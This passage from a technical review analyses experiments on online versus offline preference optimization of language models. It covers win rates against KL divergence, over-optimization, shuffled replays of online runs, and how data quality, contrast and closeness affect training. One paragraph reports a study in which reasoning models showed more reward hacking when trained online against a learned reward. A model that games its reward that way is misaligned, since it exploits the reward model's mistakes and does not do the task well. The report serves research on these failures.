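| Responses | Current policy | Fixed dataset |
| Judge of each pair | 770-million-parameter proxy | 11-billion-parameter golden model |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 4,000 or 20,000 |
| Pairs processed, at 32 per step | 128,000 | 128,000 or 640,000 |

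The offline policy gets better labels for each pair it trains on. Its labels come from the model that will decide the final score, while the online policy learns from a much smaller model that imitates those labels. In Guo and colleagues' setup, the online policy had the better labels.

To evaluate a policy, Tang and colleagues had it answer 2,048 prompts and used the golden model to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline policy. They had trained the baseline online with the golden model as the judge, so a 50% win rate is hard to reach for a policy trained without such a judge. With 2,048 comparisons, the 95% margin of error from sampling is at most about two percentage points.

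### Win rate against KL divergence

They plotted win rate against KL divergence from the SFT policy, which they estimated from responses to 256 prompts. (Their printed formula for the divergence inverts the ratio and would give negative values, but the estimation procedure in the appendix is correct.) Each point is one checkpoint from one training run. Early checkpoints lie near the left edge, and later ones generally lie further right as the policy moves away from its starting point.

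On such a plot, the method with the higher curve at a given KL divergence gained more quality for the same amount of change. The highest point on each curve shows the best policy that method produced at any stage, though a developer would have to know when to stop training to get it.

At equal KL divergence, online training generally had higher win rates, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. On every dataset, both methods improved at first and then got worse. Tang and colleagues call the gap statistically significant, but they describe no test and report the win rates only as plots.

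The difference in peak performance is stronger evidence than the difference at equal KL divergence. Tang and colleagues treat KL divergence as a budget comparable across methods, but Gao and colleagues had warned against using it that way. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The amount a policy changes doesn't determine how much its quality changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that training methods differ in how much KL divergence they use. Online and offline IPO are more comparable than reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ because they share a loss, but an offline policy might still increase its KL divergence through changes that don't help. Comparing peak heights avoids this problem because it doesn't depend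 on KL divergence.

### Imitating only the winners

IPO is a contrastive loss: it raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Offline training might do badly because of that contrast, which can push both probabilities down, rather than because its responses are stale. To check, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets with the best-of-2 loss, which ignores the losing response and maximizes

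$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,(y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Their paper has "min" in front of this expression, which would train the policy to avoid the winning responses. They clearly meant "max", because the surrounding text describes supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

The gap between online and offline training remained on two of the datasets. On Chat Arena it disappeared, and at high KL divergence offline training did slightly better. With this loss, training on the stored samples from an online run worked about as well as online training.

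The two remaining gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Choosing the better of two samples shifts the distribution only slightly. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 0.19 for $n=2$. An offline policy that learned the distribution of winners exactly would end up about that far from the policy that generated the pairs, although it could go further by memorizing particular winners. Online training repeats this selection, each time starting from a policy that has already improved. We should therefore expect online training to win under this loss even if contrastive losses caused part of the gap under IPO.

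Chat Arena doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because its winning answers came from a range of chatbots, many of them probably much stronger than a 770-million-parameter T5X model. Imitating such good answers could improve the policy a lot without any fresh samples. Tang and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning on the winners may be enough for this dataset.

### Larger policies

If small models generalize badly from fixed pairs, larger ones might not need fresh samples. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, again on three datasets, and kept the 770-million-parameter proxy. The larger policies reached higher peaks, but at roughly the same KL divergence as the small one. Gao and colleagues had also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In both studies, the proxy seems to limit how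 far a policy can diverge before its performance falls, even when the policy is larger.

For each model size, Tang and colleagues took the 90th percentile of a method's win rates as its best achievable performance and divided it by the same figure for online training. The gap between the offline and online policies narrowed slowly as size increased, and it is unclear from the trend whether it would ever close. Chat Arena was again the exception, with no clear pattern across sizes and little difference between the methods at 3 billion parameters.

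Even this slow narrowing may be partly an effect of the measure. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so ratios between them tend to approach 1 as policies improve. A constant gap of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.67 when the win rates are 40% and 60%, and 0.78 when they are 70% and 90%. The larger policies also had less training, so size wasn't the only difference. To save compute, Tang and colleagues cut the batch size from 32 to 16 and then 8, and reduced the number of steps. The 11-billion-parameter model was trained on only about half of the fine-tuning data, in a single pass.

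They expect a larger proxy to widen the gap, since Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies raise the peak gold score. A larger proxy would also make online training require more compute.

### How fair the comparison was

The tuning favoured offline training. The offline plots pool results across several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, up to 18 combinations, while online training used a single configuration. Taking the best of many noisy results makes a method look better than it is, so this probably made the gap look smaller. However, the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summarization. That might help explain the large gap on summarization, but not the large gap on helpfulness, where nobody had tuned the settings.

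Under IPO, $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 correspond to target margins of 5, 1 and 0.5, so every alternative to the baseline in the sweep set a smaller target. Longer training and higher learning rates did move the offline policies further, but nobody tried a larger target margin. How much this omission matters depends on what regularization does. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues instead that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance, although training may take longer to get there.

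Tang and colleagues deliberately excluded the extra compute that online training needs from their comparison. The longest offline runs made five times as many updates as the online ones, so a shortage of training steps can't explain the gap. But a developer with a fixed amount of hardware could use the compute saved by training offline to train a larger policy, and larger policies did better. The experiments don't show which option is best for that developer.

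The experiments also don't vary the number of preference pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that preference data and policy divergence are separate budgets, and that earlier researchers often took the proxy as given without asking how much divergence its training data could support. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave better gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Online training depends on the proxy, so its advantage might shrink or disappear on a small dataset. The offline policy would also have less data to learn from, and only an experiment could show which method's performance would drop more.

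The evaluation prompts came from the training split, and both policies had trained on them, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies perform on new prompts. The proxy had also been trained on pairs of responses to these prompts, which probably made its feedback during online training more reliable than it would be on unfamiliar ones.

The biggest reason for caution is that a model replaces people, which probably favours online training too. The golden model and the proxy belong to the same family, so the golden model's preferences may be easier for the proxy to learn, and to apply to new responses, than those of human raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between reward models could keep their results from applying to real preferences. Tang and colleagues say that their controlled setting may distort how hard reward modelling is, and note that they didn't use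 state-of-the-art models. Neither their experiment nor Guo and colleagues' study combines human evaluation with the same source of preferences for both methods.

In one respect the simulation may understate what online training can do, because the proxy never changed. A developer can collect new judgments on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. In the example above, two rounds would raise the score at $d\approx 4.5$ from 1.79 to about 3.0. Their estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for large $k$. Retraining also requires new labels, so the simulation could not include it and still compare methods on the same preferences.

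### Later studies of over-optimization in direct alignment

Tang and colleagues' offline policies got worse with further training, and a month later Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported the same rise and fall for offline DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. When $\beta$ let the policy move far from its starting point, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, even though these methods train no separate reward model. Adding a penalty on length changed the curves but didn't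 stop the decline.

IPO was the least prone to over-optimization of the three losses, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. Tang and colleagues' choice of IPO is therefore less likely to have put offline training at a disadvantage. These results also fit their finding that offline training catches up slightly as models grow.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one verdict preferring the first to the second and one preferring the reverse. If the SFT policy gave these two equal probabilities, any policy that keeps them equal minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives almost all its probability to the third response, which no one has judged.

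The problem persists in newer models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply on every base model they tested.

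To stop training early, the developer has to know when the policy is at its best. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs wasn't the one that wrote the best responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains how this can happen. A policy may learn to rank the stored responses more accurately, which lowers the loss, while giving more probability to bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain, which lowers the win rate. Finding the peak of an offline curve therefore requires sampling from the policy and having a person or model judge the results, which offline training was supposed to avoid. Tang and colleagues could locate the peaks because they could use a golden model to judge every checkpoint.

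Two groups have tried to prevent the decline without fresh samples. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, copied the golden-model setup with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With weak regularization, most of the existing offline methods they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. Their remedy multiplies the loss for each stored pair by

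$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with an upper limit so that a few pairs can't dominate training. Pairs that the current policy would be unlikely to write then count for little, which makes the fixed dataset behave more like on-policy data. Performance no longer fell after the peak, and on Anthropic's data GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to the dataset's winners in 74.0% of cases, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. Some of the stability comes from the policy learning less, though. As the policy moves away from the stored responses, the weights shrink and training gradually stalls, an effect that Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping.

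Barla and colleagues split the preference pairs into two or three parts and trained a small add-on to the model on each. They combined the policies when generating text by favouring tokens to which every policy gave a high probability. The combined policies' win rates rose and then stayed level. At its best epoch, this method won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization. Neither group trained an online policy, so their results don't show how much of the gap in peak performance such remedies would close.

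A cautious offline stage can also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained offline with a higher $\beta$ showed more reward hacking when later trained online against a learned reward. The paper attributes this to strong regularization leaving the policy with less varied responses, so that online training has fewer ways to find real improvements and moves more quickly towards the reward model's mistakes.

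## Ablations of the training data: coverage, quality and closeness to the model

The pairs in an online run differ from those in a fixed dataset in several ways. They come from thousands of successive versions of the policy, the later responses are better than the early ones, and each pair is typical of the policy's output at that step. Tang and colleagues built artificial datasets to separate these differences. They began with coverage, meaning the range of responses in the data (theorists define the word more strictly). If online training does better only because its data contains a wider range of responses, an offline policy trained on the same data should do as well.

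### Replaying an online run

Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run, along with the proxy model's label for each, and then trained a second policy offline on them.

When the second policy is trained on the pairs in their original order, offline training repeats the online run, because both start from the same SFT policy and use the same loss. In practice, the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1%. Numerical noise in the hardware made the runs drift apart slowly, but the final policies performed about equally well. Matching the runs took great care, because the learning curves diverged drastically if the second run missed one or two batches or was given the same text split into different tokens.

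So a policy can learn as much from stored pairs as from fresh ones if it sees each pair at the right point in training. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs. The shuffled dataset has the same prompts, responses and preference labels as the original online run, and therefore the same coverage. Yet policies trained on it did little better than those trained on the ordinary offline pairs, and on most tasks they still fell far short of online training. The researchers tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$, so a single badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the result.

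The proxy's mistakes can't explain the gap between the online run and the shuffled replay, because both policies learn from the same labels. Ordinary offline training is harder to compare, because the golden model labeled its pairs. Moving to the shuffled online dataset therefore improves coverage but makes the labels worse, which may have offset some of the benefit.

### The tandem experiment in game-playing agents

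The replay idea comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which based it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten that moved by itself developed normal vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues did the same with agents that play video games. An active agent plays and learns from its experience, while a passive agent learns from the same batches of data in the same order but never plays during training. The two agents otherwise differ only in their random initial weights. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse. On average, the two agents chose different moves in more than 75% of the situations the active agent encountered.

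Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to gaps in the data. The active agent seldom makes moves it rates poorly, so the passive agent learns little about them and overrates some. An active agent that overrates a move will soon try it, score badly and correct the estimate. The passive agent cannot test its estimates this way, so its errors show up only when it plays.

Several other explanations for the passive agent's poor performance failed. The agents partly learn from their own estimates of future reward, which can amplify errors, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games when it used the active agent's estimates instead. Extra updates on the same data made its performance worse. Even an agent that started with a well-trained agent's weights quickly lost its skill in most games when it learned from the frozen original's continued play. But when 10–20% of the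 data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and an equal mix removed it.

In Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiment, the learner started from different initial weights and saw the data in its original order. Tang and colleagues also call their shuffled run a tandem experiment, but it kept the initial weights and changed the order of the data. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls an agent "tandem" if it replays the batches in order and "passive" if it draws at random from everything the active agent collected. Tang and colleagues' shuffled run is closer to the passive agent.

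Shuffling breaks the match between each pair and the current policy, but it also breaks the progression from weak responses to strong ones, which might itself help training. The shuffled run therefore can't show which of the two matters. Training a policy from a different SFT run on the pairs in their original order could separate them, but Tang and colleagues report no such test. The Atari results suggest that the match matters more, since an agent with different weights still learned poorly from data in its original order. But this may not hold for SFT policies, because the Atari agents started from random weights and two SFT policies would have far more in common.

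### Why the order matters

In a fully shuffled 4,000-step run, the average pair appears about 1,300 steps before or after the step at which the policy generated it. At the start of training, the average distance is 2,000 steps, so the SFT policy has to learn from responses by much later versions of itself, including many it would almost never generate.

IPO treats such a pair like any other. Suppose the SFT policy gives its typical response a log-probability of $-60$, and gives both responses in a late pair $-120$. Training can reach the target margin of 5 by moving the winner to $-118$ and the loser to $-123$, and the policy will still write neither. The responses it does write change only as a side effect, because all responses depend on the same parameters. With a fresh pair, the same shift changes the probability of text the policy produces. A shuffled run has the reverse problem near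 its end, when it still trains on weak early responses that the policy might otherwise have stopped producing.

The training data doesn't have to match the current policy exactly. Tang and colleagues also shuffled the data to different degrees and found that performance stayed constant up to a point, then dropped significantly with more shuffling. Pairs from a slightly earlier version of the policy apparently work as well as new ones. This is compatible with the trouble they had with lost batches, because two runs can follow different paths and still produce equally good policies.

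### Where coverage explains more

On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled online dataset came much closer to online training, and the remaining difference may be noise. For that dataset, having the right responses seems to matter more than their order.

Order also made little difference with the best-of-2 loss, and policies trained on the shuffled online dataset did about as well as those trained online. One likely reason is that this loss only imitates the winners, so it can fall only if they become more probable, however improbable they are at first. IPO can instead meet its target by making the loser less probable. Another possible reason is that the online policy moves in small steps under this loss and may not change much during the run, in which case even fully shuffled pairs would be fairly close to the current policy.

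Shuffling also hurt larger policies less. As policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled online dataset closed much of the gap to online training on two of the three tasks, while training on the ordinary offline pairs closed it much more slowly. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage may explain more of the gap for large models. However, the larger policies also had shorter training runs. In a shorter run, the first and last responses differ less, so shuffling does less damage. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of size.

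The claim that coverage can't explain the gap is therefore strongest for small policies trained with IPO. But even where the shuffled dataset works well, developers can't use it to avoid online training, because only an online run can produce it.

### Training on the strong policy's responses

Poor responses in the fixed data might also make offline training less effective. This could explain the result with the shuffled online dataset, since shuffling spreads the weak early responses throughout the run.

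To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final policy from the online run, which had a very high win rate, to generate two new responses to every prompt in the dataset. The golden model labelled the pairs, and an offline policy was trained on them for up to 20,000 steps, with several learning rates. Both the responses and the labels were about as good as the setup allowed, but the offline policy was only slightly better than the SFT policy and far worse than the policy that generated the data.

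Tang and colleagues present this as a case that existing theory can't predict. They read the theory as saying that offline IPO should improve on the policy that wrote the data, and suspect that it fails because it assumes the data contain every possible response. But the formula for the ideal IPO policy, which they give in an appendix, does not promise such an improvement:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

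Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data, and $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats one of its responses. Suppose an ordinary SFT response beats the strong policy 2% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies that response's probability by $e^{0.2}\approx 1.2$. A response as good as the strong policy's own wins half the time, so its factor is $e^{5}\approx 148$. If such responses make up one millionth of the SFT policy's output, the ideal policy will still generate them only about 0.01% of the time. Under these assumptions, even a perfect solution to the IPO problem would barely differ from the SFT policy.

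The way IPO learns from a pair points in the same direction. When training starts, the policy is the SFT policy, so the margin is zero for every pair and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{IPO}}=-10\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The two responses have equal weight, so if the same strong policy wrote both, the qualities they share largely cancel out. The update then mostly reflects what makes one response slightly better than the other, and reflects little of what makes both better than an SFT response.

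Good responses may still be useful as training data despite this result. Supervised fine-tuning on the strong policy's responses would very probably have improved the SFT policy, because the policy would also have learned the qualities those responses share. It would also have brought the policy closer to the data, and preference training after that would have been a fairer test of quality.

### Quality, contrast and closeness

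Besides differing in quality from the original responses, the strong responses were ones the SFT policy was unlikely to write, and two responses from the same policy probably differed little from each other. Tang and colleagues therefore compared four datasets that combine quality, contrast and closeness to the SFT policy in different ways. All four use the same prompts and labels from the golden model. In the table, "step 800" and "step 4,000" refer to the online policy after that many training steps.

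| Sources of the two responses | Close to the SFT policy? | Contrast | Quality | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs (roughly SFT against SFT) | Both | Low | Low | Hard to beat |
| SFT against step 800 | One | High | Mixed | Similar to the original pairs, with the order depending on the task |
| Step 800 against step 4,000 | Neither | High | High | Worse than SFT against step 800 |
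| Step 4,000 against step 4,000 | Neither | Low | Highest | Slightly better than no preference training |

The original pairs count as SFT against SFT because the SFT policy was trained on them. This is only approximate, since the policy may assign higher probability to responses it was trained on than to its own new samples.

Pairing step-800 responses with step-4,000 responses raised the contrast within pairs, but these pairs were no better than the original pairs or pairs from the step-4,000 policy alone. Replacing the step-4,000 response with one from the SFT policy did help, even though it lowered the average quality. Tang and colleagues conclude that closeness to the SFT policy mattered most, since a dataset with at least one SFT response per pair resembles the first stage of an online run.

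The form of the loss may explain this, and the explanation leaves a role for quality. For any policy, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its own responses is zero. If the SFT policy generates every loser and the step-800 policy every winner, the loser's part of the first IPO update cancels out on average, leaving only imitation of the better policy. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for DPO. When the winners are fixed and the current policy keeps generating the losers, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the winners plus a KL penalty. In their experiments on two datasets, the two methods scored nearly the same on a chat benchmark, with 19.0 against 18.7 for one dataset and 37.6 against 35.8 for the other.

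Pairs of step-800 and step-4,000 responses don't allow this cancellation. The loser is better than most of what the SFT policy writes, and the first updates make the policy less likely to write such responses. Tang and colleagues' result may therefore depend more on where the loser comes from than on how close the data are to the model overall. Pairing SFT losers with step-4,000 winners would have tested this, since it combines a close loser with a distant and very good winner.

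In all four datasets, better responses were also further from the SFT policy, so the ablation does not measure how much quality and closeness each contribute. The difference in quality is also uncertain, because Tang and colleagues inferred it from the number of training steps. The harmlessness task generally needed fewer steps, so the policy's quality on that task may have changed little between steps 800 and 4,000. The ablation does support a ranking of these four datasets on these tasks.

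### Later evidence on the quality of the winner

Response quality mattered in Pan and colleagues' main experiments. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of responses from two public datasets, Open Assistant 2 and UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used a reward model to sort five responses into tiers from worst to best, then varied either the winner or the loser in the pair. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers with reference answers and corrects for length. Before this training, the model scored 12.7.

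| Pairs | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loser, winner from low tier to best | 15.2 to 20.9 | 25.8 to 36.5 |
| Best winner, loser from high tier to worst | 19.2 to 20.9 | 33.6 to 36.5 |

Better winners also widen the contrast when the loser stays the same, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effects of winner quality and contrast. Better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the contrast was roughly constant, while a wider contrast added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were identical. Winner quality had a much smaller effect on other benchmarks. For example, training on UltraFeedback pairs that used the worst response as the loser gave grade-school mathematics scores between 78.6 and 80.4, which did not rise steadily with the winner's quality.

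Pan and colleagues' results conflict with DeepMind's quality test partly because the experiments were designed differently. Tang and colleagues improved both responses at once, so much of the improvement could cancel out, whereas Pan and colleagues improved only the winner. This difference doesn't explain why Pan and colleagues' model still reached 33.6 when good responses served as losers, while Tang and colleagues' small policy did poorly with good losers from step 800. That may depend on how likely each model was to produce good responses before preference training. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had learned from answers written by humans and strong chat models, and probably assigned good responses fairly high probability from the start. Tang and colleagues' much smaller SFT policy had trained only on the responses in the original pairs, both good and bad.

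### Later evidence on contrast

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) more directly challenges the finding that contrast does little by itself. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it could have written itself.

The simplest test measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, because the model had learned to favor more headings and went far beyond the number in either example. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1.

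The effect also appeared in general ability, though it was much less extreme. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, which matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's official preference dataset, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

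Geng and colleagues repeated this with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the difference in quality grew, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Once the winning answer was about as good as the policy's own answers, improving it further added little. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results on the same starting model. Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly with differences that were already large enough for the gains to level off. Their strongest effects were also on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests.

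These successes also used distant data, in that other models wrote both responses. That is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's emphasis on closeness. Two failures among the 21 pairings fit DeepMind's results better. Training the 8-billion-parameter policy to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. During these runs, the policy became less likely to write either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, which could also have happened in Tang and colleagues' quality test. This can't be the whole explanation, because pairing the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models didn't make the policy worse.

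### Later evidence on closeness

Whether a model learns more from its own responses seems to depend on how good they already are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared pairs of the model's own responses with pairs from UltraFeedback, which other models wrote. The same preference model labelled both. The scores are again from AlpacaEval 2.0.

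| Model before training | Score before | After UltraFeedback pairs | After the model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round of UltraFeedback pairs | 20.77 | 23.77 | 33.28 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively, gained most from its own responses. Zephyr gained most from other models' responses at first, then from its own. Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses. Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, a model needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer. In the second, it benefits more from high-quality responses close to its own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning did better with pairs from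 a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than with its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own.

DeepMind's policies had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so on this account they should have gained more from other models' responses. But the two kinds of experiment differ in what a policy could learn from the distant data. UltraFeedback contains answers by models much stronger than Zephyr. Tang and colleagues' strong responses came from the same 770-million-parameter model after further training, and probably contained little knowledge that the SFT policy lacked.

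The type of task matters as well. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, took the small gap on Chat Arena as a hint that a model's own responses help less with open-ended requests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, pairs sampled from the model itself gave better results than UltraFeedback pairs on mathematics and coding prompts, by 5.72 and 7.02 percentage points. UltraFeedback pairs did better on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.85 and 3.29 points. They sampled the on-policy pairs from the starting model and then kept them fixed, so their results concern only the initial shift between the data and the policy, not the drift that hurt the shuffled replay.

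Training on a mixture of the model's own pairs and a fixed dataset often worked better than training on either alone. Li and Khashabi trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on equal shares of its own pairs and UltraFeedback pairs, and it scored 20.64 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 15.17 for its own pairs alone and 14.23 for UltraFeedback alone. Pan and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected responses were the model's own. When these made up 10% of the data, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the preferred responses were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. In this experiment, closeness to the model helped more when the preferred responses were better, an interaction that could not be seen in DeepMind's four datasets.

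## Measurements inside the model: classification accuracy against quality of text

Tang and colleagues also tested an explanation based on the model rather than its data. Preference training depends on telling better responses from worse ones. In online training the proxy preference model does this, while in offline training the policy must learn to do it itself. If the policy judges less accurately than the preference model, that might explain why offline training produces worse responses. If this explanation is right, a policy that judges more accurately should also write better responses.

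### How a policy judges a pair

A policy can classify pairs without any change to the model. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, compute

$$f_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

A positive value means the policy classifies $y_1$ as the better response, and a negative value means it classifies $y_2$ as better. This value is calculated like the margin $m$ from the training losses, but without needing to know the winner in advance. The policy classifies a pair correctly when $m$ is above zero.

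The classification depends on how much each response's log-probability has changed since supervised fine-tuning, not on which response the policy is now more likely to write. Suppose the SFT policy gives $y_1$ a log-probability of $-60$ and $y_2$ one of $-50$, and training moves them to $-61$ and $-54$. The trained policy is still about a thousand times more likely to write $y_2$, but the classifier picks $y_1$ because its log-probability fell by only 1, while that of $y_2$ fell by 4. Before preference training begins, the policy is identical to the SFT policy, so $f_\theta$ is zero for every pair and accuracy starts at chance.

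### Accuracy against the golden model

Tang and colleagues took the golden preference model's verdicts as the correct answers.

| Classifier | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy preference model | Its training pairs | About 70–90%, depending on the task |
| Offline policy | Fixed dataset | 60–70% after training |
| Online policy | Fixed dataset | Slightly below 50% |
| Online and offline policies | Their own samples | No better than chance |

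Tang and colleagues also tested the classifiers on pairs generated during an online run, sampled near ten evenly spaced checkpoints. The proxy model was generally much more accurate than both policies. Its accuracy fell as the run went on and the responses looked less like its training data. The researchers suggest that this decline partly explains over-optimization in online training.

These measurements are rough. The accuracies on the fixed dataset come from 256 pairs and have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Those along the online run come from 64 pairs per checkpoint and have a standard error of about 6 points. On 256 pairs, an accuracy of 65% is clearly better than guessing, but 47% isn't clearly worse than guessing. Most of the curves also come from a single run with the default settings, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

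The online policy never trains on the fixed pairs, which helps explain its poor score. Tang and colleagues describe its training as a moving target, because once the policy has learned a little from one batch, it writes different responses, and the next batch tests it on those. If its accuracy is below 50%, length could be one reason. As a policy moves away from its starting point, each token of an old response tends to become a little less likely. If every token drops by 0.05 in log-probability, a 100-token preferred response drops by 5 and an 80-token rejected response by only 4, so the rejected response is classified as the better one.

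The results on the policies' own samples are harder to square with theory. For the ideal IPO policy,

$$f^*(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{1}{\beta}\big[p(y_1\succ\mu\mid x)-p(y_2\succ\mu\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is again the policy that generated the training pairs. If the golden preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better response always has the larger chance of beating $\mu$'s responses, so the ideal policy would classify every pair correctly, including pairs of its own samples. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal. They also note that online IPO doesn't directly optimize this accuracy, because it leaves out the same gradient term as OAIF. The test may simply have been too small as well. With 256 pairs, a true accuracy of 55% would often pass for chance.

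### Two claims about accuracy

Offline policies classified the pairs in the fixed dataset more accurately than online policies but generated worse text. Across checkpoints of offline runs, accuracy correlated little with win rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that making a policy more accurate on the fixed pairs, for example with another loss or a larger model, is unlikely to improve its responses much. They also caution against concluding that better classification makes the text worse, since online training doesn't aim at accuracy on any fixed dataset.

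The lack of correlation between accuracy and win rate is weaker evidence than the difference between the two groups, because sampling error makes real correlations look smaller. If the true accuracies varied by about 3 points between checkpoints, as much as the standard error, the measured correlation would be about 30% smaller than the real one. Win rates also rose and then fell during training while accuracy generally went up, so a positive correlation early in a run and a negative one later could cancel out.

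The judge's accuracy may still matter. During online training, the proxy's judgment determines which response is preferred, so the policy can improve even if it would classify the same pair no better than chance. Tang and colleagues never varied the proxy's accuracy, so their experiments can't measure its effect. Guo and colleagues did vary the judge, and online DPO lost to offline DPO with their smallest annotator but won easily with their largest. The proxy's higher accuracy on new responses therefore remains a possible cause of the online advantage. Later experiments outside DeepMind test the role of a separate preference model more directly.

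### A stricter measure of ranking

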